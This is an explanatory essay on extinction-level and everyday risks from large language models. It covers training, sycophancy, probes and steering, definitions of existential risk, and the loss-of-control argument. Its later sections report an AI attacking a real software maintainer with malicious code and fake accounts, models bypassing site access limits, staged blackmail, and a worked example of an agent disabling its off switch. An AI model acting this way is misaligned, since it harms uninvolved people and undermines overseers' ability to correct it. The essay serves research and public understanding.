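# Existential and Mundane Risks from Large Language Models

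## How language models are trained, used and examined from the inside

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many AI researchers worry that more capable successors could cause human extinction or permanently cripple civilisation. Many people, including some of the same researchers, worry about everyday damage from existing models, such as false information and users becoming dependent on chatbots in ways that hurt them. People disagree about how these fears relate. Both kinds of harm may grow out of the same features of the models, or enough small harms could add up to a catastrophe. Some critics argue instead that talk of extinction mainly draws attention away from people who need help today. Part of this dispute concerns the inner workings of models, so it helps to know how developers build them and how researchers study them.

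### Predicting the next word

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pre-training. They gather a vast body of writing, most of it by people. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) lists fiction, conversations, news and forum posts as examples. Software splits this writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point in the text the model has to estimate which token comes next.

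Given the words "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.60 to "Paris", 0.05 to "a", and tiny amounts to thousands of others. The training software then calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was "Paris", the penalty is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51. The software then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of stored numbers that determine how it turns input into output) very slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. If "Paris" later gets a probability of 0.90, the penalty falls to about 0.11. Training repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

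A trained model writes by picking a token according to the probabilities it has predicted, adding that token to the text, and predicting again. A paragraph takes a hundred or more of these steps, and each step depends on all the text so far.

Predicting what people write requires some understanding of those people. A frustrated customer words a complaint differently from a satisfied one, as Sofroniew and colleagues point out, so a model that tracks the customer's mood will predict the next line better. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) note in *The Assistant Axis* that a model that can predict what a character might say can therefore also play that character. The same pre-trained model can continue a physics lecture or a conspiracy theorist's post. The penalty depends only on whether the prediction matched the text, so training favors true statements only to the extent that the people who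 wrote the text were right.

### Turning a predictor into an assistant

A model that has only been pre-trained is poor at conversation. It may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training is the further training that turns such a model into an assistant. Developers often begin by training the model to predict tokens as before, but only on a collection of good conversations. They then train it using people's judgements of its answers.

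Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, outline the common method. Human raters compare answers to the same prompt and pick the one they like better. People are far too slow to judge every answer a model produces in training, so developers train a second program, a preference model, to predict the raters' choices. The preference model gives each answer a score, r. In the standard version, the scores of answers A and B are related to the raters' choices like this:

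P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean that raters are equally likely to choose either answer. If A scores one point higher, about 73 raters in 100 would choose it. Once the preference model fits the recorded choices well, it scores the language model's answers in place of the raters, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. The language model is then being optimised for predicted human approval, which usually but not always goes along with quality.

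Raters can prefer a false answer to an accurate one. Suppose a parent tells the model that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, says this is going into a child's school project, and asks for confirmation. Answer A agrees and calls it a wonderful fact to include. Answer B correctly says that nobody can see the wall from the Moon with the naked eye, and offers a true fact instead. But many raters believe the story about the wall, so B looks to them like a mistake, and a slightly disappointing one. If 73 out of 100 raters prefer A, the preference model will learn to score A about a point higher, and training will then reward the language model more for agreeing than for being accurate, even though nobody asked for flattery. Raters don't have to favour the pleasant answer every time, since a modest lean across many thousands of comparisons is enough to push the model towards agreeing.

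The result is called sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback can encourage it. They add that most collections of preference data record what people like in the moment, before they see the consequences of an answer, so a model that does well on them may still serve its users badly over the long run.

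Developers now also often write a specification, sometimes called a constitution, that describes how the model should behave, and they generate training examples from it. A rule against empty praise can work against raters' tendency to favor it. Human feedback still has a central role in post-training, according to Sharma and colleagues.

This training produces a persona, the character a model plays when it answers, which by default is a helpful assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to a novelist and the assistant to a character in the novel. Developers can train the character to be helpful and honest, but they cannot specify its behaviour for every situation. In situations the developers did not cover, the model falls back on what it learned about people in pre-training.

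### Chatbots, agents and how many people use them

A chatbot replies to messages, so its mistakes affect the world only when a person reads a reply and acts on it. An agent is a language model that uses software tools to act over many steps with little supervision. A chatbot and an agent can run on the same model and differ mostly in the software around it. An agent's model writes a command in an agreed format, for instance to search a website or send an email. A program carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then predicts the next step. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. An early mistake can therefore affect every later step while nobody is checking.

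Agents have recently become a consumer product. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, launched one called Dots in September 2026. It can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user lets it use (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). In December the company extended it from subscribers who pay $100 a month to those who pay $20. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example in which a television drops in price by $300 a few weeks after the user bought one. The agent spots the sale, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request, needing only the user's approval before that last step.

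ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, up from a little over 900 million in February 2026, and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to company figures reported by Faisal (2026) in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. Google's chief executive put its Gemini app at one billion users in October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, makes clear that this is a monthly figure, so it includes occasional users whom a weekly count would miss. The two figures therefore can't be used to rank the products, and they can't be added together because many people use both.

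People also increasingly use chatbots to look things up. OpenAI says ChatGPT now handles about one search-like query for every five that Google handles. The company has not explained how it made the comparison, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. All of these counts come from the companies themselves.

### Activations, vectors, probes and steering

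So far we have considered only the text that goes into a model and the text that comes out. Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal computations, which anyone who has the model's files can inspect.

A model predicts the next token by doing arithmetic in a series of stages, or layers. Each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. Unlike the parameters, which are fixed after training, the activations change with the text. Researchers can easily record them, but people can't tell what they mean by reading the numbers.

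The list of activations can be treated as a point in space. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, three fix a point in a room, and several thousand fix a point in a space that nobody can picture but that follows the same rules. Many concepts correspond to a direction in this space, which researchers call a vector. To find one, they collect texts in which the concept is present and texts in which it is absent, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. Sofroniew and colleagues used this approach for emotions. They had a model write short stories in which a character feels a particular emotion, averaged the activations over each story from the fiftieth token on (by which point the emotion should be apparent), and subtracted the average across all the emotions. Lu and colleagues used a similar method for personas, subtracting the average over many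 characters the model played from the average for the default assistant.

The arithmetic is easy to follow if the activations have only two numbers in them. Say that texts with the concept average (5, 4) and texts without it average (1, 1). The difference is (4, 3), an arrow of length 5. Dividing by that length gives an arrow of length 1 that points the same way:

v = (0.8, 0.6)

Now a new text comes along, and its activation is h = (3, 1). To read off how much of the concept it contains, researchers project h onto v, which means measuring how far h reaches in the direction of v:

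reading = (h · v) / ‖v‖ = (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6) / 1 = 3.0

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, which is 1. The average reading is 6.4 for texts with the concept and 1.4 for texts without it, so the midpoint is 3.9. The new text's reading of 3.0 is not far below the midpoint, but a simple rule would class the text as lacking the concept. A measurement like this, which estimates from the activations whether a concept or property is present, is called a probe. Sofroniew and colleagues use the word for the projection itself. Other researchers train their probes, using a fitting procedure to choose the direction and cut-off that best separate two sets of labelled examples.

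Steering uses the same vector to change the model's behaviour. Researchers add a multiple of v to the activation while the model is running:

h′ = h + λv

The number λ sets the strength of the steering. With λ = 2 the activation becomes (3 + 1.6, 1 + 1.2) = (4.6, 2.2), and its reading rises from 3.0 to 5.0, well past the halfway mark. With λ = −3 it becomes (0.6, −0.8) and the reading drops to zero. The reading along (−0.6, 0.8), the direction at right angles to v, stays at −1 for every λ. The later layers then work from the altered numbers, which changes the model's output. The model's parameters stay the same, so it behaves as before once the researchers stop adding the vector. Lu and colleagues add it at a middle layer, for every token. Researchers have used the same method to make a chatbot more or less relationship-seeking in a trial with human users.

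The effect of a value such as λ = 2 depends on the size of the activations, which varies between models and layers. Both teams therefore state the strength relative to the average length of the activations at the relevant layer. If that average were 4, a strength of 0.5 would mean λ = 2. Too little steering has no visible effect, while too much produces activations unlike any in training and can make the text strange. When Lu and colleagues steered models strongly away from the assistant persona, the models often adopted a mystical, theatrical style.

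A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about a concept, but the model may not use it. The vector may also have picked up something that often appeared alongside the concept in the sample texts, such as winter if most of the sad stories were set then. Sofroniew and colleagues found this kind of contamination in their vectors. They removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text, but think some contamination probably remains. Steering is a better test of cause because researchers change one thing and observe the effect. However, an effect that appears only at strengths the model never reaches without steering may have little bearing on how it ordinarily works.

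Lu and colleagues studied versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama, whose parameters anyone can download, so other researchers can repeat the measurements. Sofroniew and colleagues were able to study the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because they work at Anthropic, which developed the model and does not release its parameters. Outsiders can test the behaviour of a closed model, but they need the company's cooperation to check a claim about its activations.

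## What makes a risk existential, catastrophic or mundane

Whether a chatbot or an agent could pose an existential risk depends partly on what the term covers, and writers use it differently. Probably the most cited definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He counts a risk as existential if it could cause the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", or could drastically and permanently destroy that life's potential to develop in desirable ways. If either happens, the event is an existential catastrophe.

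### Three definitions of existential risk

Because the definition includes the loss of potential, it covers many outcomes in which nobody dies. Bostrom measures potential against "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable. If progress stopped permanently a little above today's level, it would be an existential catastrophe, even if everyone were comfortable. A rich future in which machines without consciousness had replaced people would also be an existential catastrophe, because nobody would be there to enjoy it.

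The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) lists three forms this could take: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world whose civilisation is stuck in a terrible form. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent. Extinction destroys potential, so Ord did not need to name it separately, and Ord's "humanity" is shorthand that includes intelligent successors to our species. But Ord adds a condition missing from Bostrom's wording. As Kasirzadeh (2024) points out in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Ord reserves "catastrophe" for a single decisive event and excludes a combination of events that is bad only in sum.

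In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) use "existential risk" mainly for extinction. They acknowledge the broader definitions but observe that the current argument about AI is mostly about extinction. The US Congress also defined existential risk as the risk of extinction alone in a 2022 law, quoted by Pielke (2024) in *Global Existential Risks*. This narrower definition has a practical advantage, because people with very different values can agree on whether anybody is left alive but may never agree on whether humanity has fulfilled its potential.

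The narrow definition leaves out some outcomes that seem about as bad as extinction. Greaves gives the example of a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population scraping a living from the land, with advanced civilisation never returning. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a world government that uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the existential catastrophe, even though most of the damage occurred when the regime took power.

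Taken literally, "extinction" can also include too much. Greaves notes that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, and that our species might evolve into another without any disaster. Bostrom's definition avoids both problems by referring to the "premature" extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life".

Existential risk can be defined as the risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable loss of humanity's potential, which fits both Bostrom's and Ord's use of the term. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend the self-explanatory term "extinction risk" for anyone who means only extinction.

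### Where catastrophic and mundane risk begin

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale from which humanity could still recover. Many writers count existential catastrophes as the worst kind of catastrophe, but it is useful to separate the two because recovery makes such a difference. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because human history might continue for another billion years. The 99 per cent war would be catastrophic but not existential if the survivors rebuilt.

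The lower boundary is vaguer. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, finds no single crisp definition of global catastrophic risk. According to Pielke, the 2022 US law refers to events that significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale. California's 2025 law on advanced AI sets a far lower threshold for "catastrophic risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A chemical attack that killed 60 people could meet the Californian standard but fall far short of the federal one.

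Like legislators, authors use these terms inconsistently. Swoboda and colleagues found that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who warns of extinction, appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. Aidan Gomez, who criticises the focus on such dangers, also switches freely between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks".

A mundane risk is a risk of harm that is limited in scope and familiar in kind, even if the harm is grave for the person who suffers it. Kasirzadeh and others speak of "social" or "ethical" risks, such as misinformation, discrimination and leaks of personal data. The two categories overlap a good deal, but a social risk can be wide in scope. For example, a government could inflict mass surveillance on a billion people.

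### Four meanings of "risk"

The word "risk" causes trouble of its own. Kasirzadeh distinguishes four uses, which are easiest to see in a single case, such as a chatbot that gives medical advice. "Risk" can mean the unwanted event, for instance that a patient follows false advice and falls ill. It can mean a cause of that event, as when someone calls the chatbot's poor testing a risk. It can mean the event's probability, say 1 per cent. Or it can mean the probability multiplied by the consequence. Kasirzadeh multiplies a 1 per cent chance of wrong advice by an average liability claim of $500,000:

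0.01 × $500,000 = $5,000 per consultation

People can agree on the probability and severity of every outcome and still disagree about which risk is greatest, because they mean different things by "risk". Suppose Ana says that extinction is the greatest risk from AI, and Ben replies that misinformation is a greater risk because it is already happening. Ana is multiplying probability by severity, so even a small chance of extinction counts for a great deal, while Ben is comparing only probabilities.

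They could similarly misunderstand each other about causes. Ana calls sycophancy an existential risk, meaning that flattering advice to a government might one day contribute to a disaster. Ben answers that flattery has never wiped anybody out. Ben is right, but he is treating flattery as the harmful event, while Ana means that it is a possible cause.

Bostrom classifies risks by how many people an event would affect and how badly, and treats probability as a separate variable. An asteroid strike that would kill everyone is therefore an existential risk even if its probability is one in a billion. Calling AI an existential risk in this sense means that it could lead to an outcome of existential severity, however likely or unlikely that outcome is.

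### Six ways in which harms differ

Risks differ in severity, the number of people affected, reversibility, probability, nearness in time and quality of evidence. A harm can score high on one of these dimensions and low on another. People often conflate them by treating existential risks as severe, worldwide, permanent, unlikely, distant and speculative, and mundane risks as mild, local, temporary, common, present and well documented.

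Bostrom's chart of risks separates the severity of a harm from the number of people it affects. A fatal car crash is "crushing" but personal, while global warming of 0.01°C affects the whole world imperceptibly. Existential risks are those whose harm is crushing and extends to all or nearly all future generations. Whether a harm is reversible depends on who has to recover, since a town recovers from a fatal car crash even though the person killed does not.

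Probability and quality of evidence are also easy to confuse. A fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and the evidence for that figure is excellent. Someone might also give a 50 per cent chance that AI systems will escape human control by 2050, but base that figure on little more than judgement. Weak evidence of danger is no reason to assume safety. Bostrom compares the situation to standing outside a cave without knowing whether a hungry lion is inside. The cave may be empty, but as far as anyone outside can tell, it is unsafe to enter. The comparison doesn't show that a lion is likely, though, and a person who had to enter one cave or another would want to know how likely a lion was.

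How soon a risk might occur is a poor guide to its scale. An epidemic that somebody starts next month with a language model's help could be catastrophic, while a household robot that breaks its owner's wrist in 2060 would be a mundane harm. Timing does affect the evidence available, because researchers can study the users of today's chatbots but can only make inferences about systems that nobody has built.

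### Four hard cases

Suppose a person talks to a chatbot every day for months, becomes more and more isolated, and dies by suicide. This is a mundane harm by the definition above, but the word sounds wrong because nothing could be more severe or less reversible for the person who died. The harm is mundane only in scope and kind, like the car crash in Bostrom's chart.

The label is harder to apply if the chatbot's design contributed to the death, because every user gets the same design. If a flaw in a product with ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users contributed to one death per million users, the total would be 1,200. Each death would still be limited in scope, but the same flaw would have contributed to all of them. It is unclear from the definitions whether 1,200 deaths across many countries count as harm "on a very large scale".

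When false information decides a national election, millions of people live under a government they would not otherwise have had, but most are not severely harmed, and they can usually vote it out a few years later. People were spreading lies about candidates long before computers existed. On those facts the harm is mundane. But if the winner starts a nuclear war or abolishes elections, the result could be catastrophic or existential, and the false information would be one of its causes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) lists the manipulation of information through synthetic media beside the spread of nuclear and biological weapons. That is a reasonable list of causes, but a reader could wrongly assume that the harms are equally large. It is also hard to prove that false information decided an election, because in a close race a scandal,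 the weather and a false story may each have moved enough votes to change the result.

An AI-assisted epidemic that killed a million people, about one person in 8,000 worldwide, would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would recover. Bostrom notes that even the Spanish flu and the two world wars scarcely show on a graph of world population. Epidemics are also familiar, so familiarity alone doesn't make a harm mundane. This kind of epidemic wouldn't require an AI with aims of its own. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish the misuse of AI, for example to make biological weapons, from AI systems that pursue goals against human interests, and regard both as possible routes to extinction. The same kind of attack could therefore be catastrophic or existential, depending on how deadly the virus was.

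The hardest case to classify is a slow, nonviolent loss of human influence. Companies, courts and ministries could hand more and more decisions to AI systems, which work faster and usually decide better. Most people would live comfortably, but after some decades they could no longer change how their institutions work. This isn't an existential risk if the term means extinction. It may not even be a global catastrophe in the usual sense. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* observes that some existential catastrophes would involve no sudden spike in deaths or economic damage. The loss of influence is existential under Bostrom's definition if it permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential.

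But people may never be sure that the loss is permanent. Greaves describes a world dictatorship with about a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. The best future is still possible, so if "potential" means the best possible future, humanity has lost none of it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid this result by defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a future under human control is worth 100, a future under the machines is worth 5, and people have a 1 per cent chance of regaining control:

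0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95

If people had previously been certain to stay in control, the loss is about 94 per cent, which is existential by any reasonable standard. But someone who values a comfortable life under competent machines at 80 will get an expected value of 80.2, a loss of only about 20 per cent. These two people disagree about whether the outcome is an existential catastrophe, even though they agree on what will happen. Bostrom accepts that the concept depends partly on values.

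It can also be hard to say when an existential catastrophe happens. Ord's condition of a single decisive event fits a coup better than decades of delegation, and Kasirzadeh proposes a separate category for existential risks that build up from smaller harms. A point of no return might also pass unnoticed. In another of Greaves's examples, only a dictatorship's inner circle knows that it is impossible to remove. Greaves places the catastrophe at the takeover, even though everyone else may never stop hoping that the regime will fall.

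### Whether the labels are fair

"Mundane" means dull in ordinary English, and a bereaved parent could reasonably object to it. "Existential" has the opposite problem of making a guess sound like a finding. *Democratising Risk* argues that abstract and ambiguous definitions in this field often hide moral and empirical assumptions. Critics can point to a 2023 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google to speak about the technology's dangers. Kasirzadeh reports that he contrasted those dangers with researcher Timnit Gebru's concerns about AI's ethical risks, which he said were not "existentially serious". He may have meant only that the harms Gebru studies would not end civilisation, but it is easy to hear the remark as ranking those harms lower.

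The usual reply is that the labels describe scope, not moral weight. A company may owe a great deal to one vulnerable customer, and a harm that would affect everyone may be too unlikely to deserve much attention. This reply defends the definitions better than it defends how people use them. Bostrom also argues that existential risks are more serious than any other risks of the same probability, and readers may absorb that conclusion along with the vocabulary. Writers who call a harm existential can guard against this by stating how likely they think it is and on what evidence.

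### What counts as "AI safety"

A related dispute is over what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that it should include all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. Many people in the field define it similarly, but in practice often limit it to catastrophes caused by future systems. For example, one group of prominent researchers describes "The AI Safety Problem" as the threat that advanced AI could end the human species or permanently disempower it. The definition affects who gets funding, whose papers conferences accept and which experts governments consult.

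Harding and Kirk-Giannini first argue that the narrow definition doesn't fit the field's work. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and methods such as interpretability are useful against many kinds of harm. The harms can also have a common source. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the text it learned from.

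Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that the broad definition would prevent more harm. Funders who judge every project by how much harm it is likely to prevent can pick the best ones, whereas a rule that favours catastrophic risks excludes some good projects in advance. Such a rule might also let companies talk about safety while resisting regulation of the products they already sell. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would like AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

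One worry is that work on catastrophic risks would lose support. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first wherever it was expected to prevent the most harm, though they suspect that often it wouldn't be. Their answer assumes that funders can judge both kinds of work equally well, but they also say that technical work is much easier to do and assess on existing systems. Funders who want measurable results could therefore neglect research on future systems even when it would prevent more harm. A separate field would give that research some protection.

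## The argument that AI systems could escape human control

Research on future AI systems matters most to people who think those systems could escape human control. They fear that AI systems far more capable than people could pursue aims nobody intended, and that people could neither correct them nor shut them down. Many who hold this fear build AI for a living. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue against making it such a priority, but they acknowledge that some of the field's top experts signed the statement. Company executives signed too, which made some critics suspicious, but Swoboda and colleagues point out that the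 signatories also included academics, politicians and others without the executives' interests.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. The signatories were worried about the speed of that automation, but not necessarily about extinction.

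### The argument in five premises

Swoboda and colleagues trace the reasoning to writers such as Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It has five premises:

1. Developers will build AI systems much more capable than people.
2. Training will not reliably give these systems the aims that developers intend.
3. A system with other aims will have reason to gain resources and resist correction.
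4. It will have the means to do so.
5. People will not notice and stop it in time.

If all five are true, people lose control to a system whose aims differ from theirs. This can end badly even if the system isn't hostile. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) gives the example of systems designed to maximise economic production, which might automate the whole economy and leave most people to starve.

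### Will developers build much more capable systems?

The best support for this premise is a possible feedback loop. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own intelligence would become better at improving it, and so on, a process people now call an intelligence explosion. This was speculation for half a century, but in 2026 outside researchers tried to measure whether something like it had begun.

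METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times that rate would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

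METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the team ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

The estimate is fragile, though. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's team found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. The assessment says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

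The strongest reason to doubt the feedback loop is that, besides writing code, research involves coming up with good ideas and waiting for experiments to run. If that other work is a strict bottleneck, a possibility that Kwa, a METR researcher, discussed in July 2026, there is a ceiling on what faster coding can achieve. Suppose researchers spend half their time on code. If coding took no time, they could spend all their time on the other work and double their output, but further improvements in coding wouldn't help. METR's estimate is some evidence against a low ceiling because it measures how fast the models improve rather than how fast people write software, but it can't show that the ceiling is far away.

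METR's finding therefore supports the premise that much more capable systems are coming, but it is not evidence about what goals those systems would have or whether people could stop them.

Forecasters disagree about how soon such AI systems will arrive. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* five days after METR's assessment. The group now thinks that AI capable of replacing the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development substantially. It gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so its forecast adds little independent support to METR's.

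The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Anyone who accepts this slower forecast therefore still has to consider the possibility of very short notice.

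Some recent forecasts have also been too cautious. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Does training produce the intended aims?

Swoboda and colleagues use the story of King Midas to show how hard it is to specify what we want. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then couldn't eat. Raters make a similar mistake when they reward a chatbot for agreeing with them.

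Better instructions would solve only part of the problem, because training rewards behaviour, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. For example, if developers reward a model whenever its code passes a set of tests, the model could learn to write correct code, or to make the tests pass by any available method. Both aims would earn full marks, and they would lead to the same behaviour until the model got a chance to edit the tests.

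The most detailed evidence from 2026 comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July it gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise in a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. According to AISI (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. AISI found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

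An innocent explanation is that the model mistook the maintainer for part of the exercise. Its reasoning did describe its targets as simulated, and AISI at first found the evidence mixed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the moment before the attack in a simulation. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers inserted as many as 16 pieces of evidence into that summary that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the situation.

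With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but with all 16 it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Mythos 5 often gave bad justifications. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid justification the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

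Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. This result depends partly on the question, since only three showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real.

These experiments support the premise that training does not reliably produce the intended aims. Mythos 5 could often say what was wrong with the attack and carried it out anyway, so a system can know about a value without acting on it. This weakens a popular objection to the premise. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values such as not killing people. A system trained on human writing will probably know a great deal about those values, but it may not act on them.

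A better objection is that a fault like this is far from an alien goal. Mythos 5 was trying to finish a task people had given it, and the replays did not test whether it would resist being shut down. The same is true of the milder conduct described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and in other cases worked around access restrictions. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and cut live web access for its internal evaluations. These cases again support the premise about aims, because the models did things their developers did not intend, but they provide no evidence that a model would try to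 keep itself running or could overpower anyone.

Developers may also be fixing the fault. Claude Opus 5.5, the newest Anthropic model in the replays, did not attack. But AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The models may be better trained, or they may recognise tests more often. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that recognising tests explains part of the improvement, in which case some of it might disappear outside the laboratory.

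### Would a system with other aims resist correction?

A system's final goals are what it ultimately pursues, and its instrumental goals are steps toward them. Very different final goals can lead to the same instrumental ones. Whatever its final goals, a system will usually do better if it keeps running, has more resources, becomes more intelligent and keeps its present goals. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis, and it doesn't assume that the system fears death or enjoys power.

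Suppose a system that plans deliveries always picks the action with the highest expected score. It scores 10 if it finishes the job and 0 if somebody shuts it down first, which has a 20 per cent chance of happening. Disabling the off switch would remove that risk but lower its score by 0.5 because of the time and effort involved. The system would therefore disable the switch, since its expected score is 9.5 if it does and 8 if it doesn't.

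Leave the switch alone: 0.8 × 10 = 8

Disable the switch: 10 − 0.5 = 9.5

The system disables the switch. The numbers would be the same if it were curing a disease or counting paperclips.

Critics can object that developers can give the system a reason to accept correction. If they subtract a further 3 points for interfering with the switch, disabling it scores only 6.5 and the system leaves it alone. So the thesis describes what a system would have reason to do when nothing in its aims weighs strongly enough against doing it. Defenders can reply that developers would have to instil this penalty through the same unreliable training, and make it large enough. If finishing the job were worth 100 points, disabling the switch would score 96.5 even with the penalty, while leaving it alone would score 80.

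It is also unclear how well language models fit the description of a single-minded planner. Baum notes that some researchers prefer to say the models have "objectives" instead of goals. A model that can play many characters may not have one stable set of aims, and an agent that works for an hour and stops has little use for power. The description fits better as agents take on longer tasks, where obstacles and interruptions matter more.

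There is little direct evidence for this premise. Models have resorted to blackmail in staged tests, but in the real incidents of 2026 they got around obstacles to a task and showed no sign of protecting themselves. The fake accounts come closest to what the thesis predicts, because the model needed the maintainer's approval to reach its goal and tried to manipulate the maintainer to get it.

### Would it have the means?

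Baum lists six capabilities that a takeover might require: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and producing economic value. In 2024 Baum judged that language models fell well short of what might be needed, and recommended watching for changes and governing more aggressively if warning signs appeared. Some warning signs have now appeared, since METR's estimate concerns AI that helps to improve AI, and the AISI incident combined hacking with an attempt to manipulate a person. But pressuring one software maintainer takes far less capability than defeating a society that is trying to defend itself.

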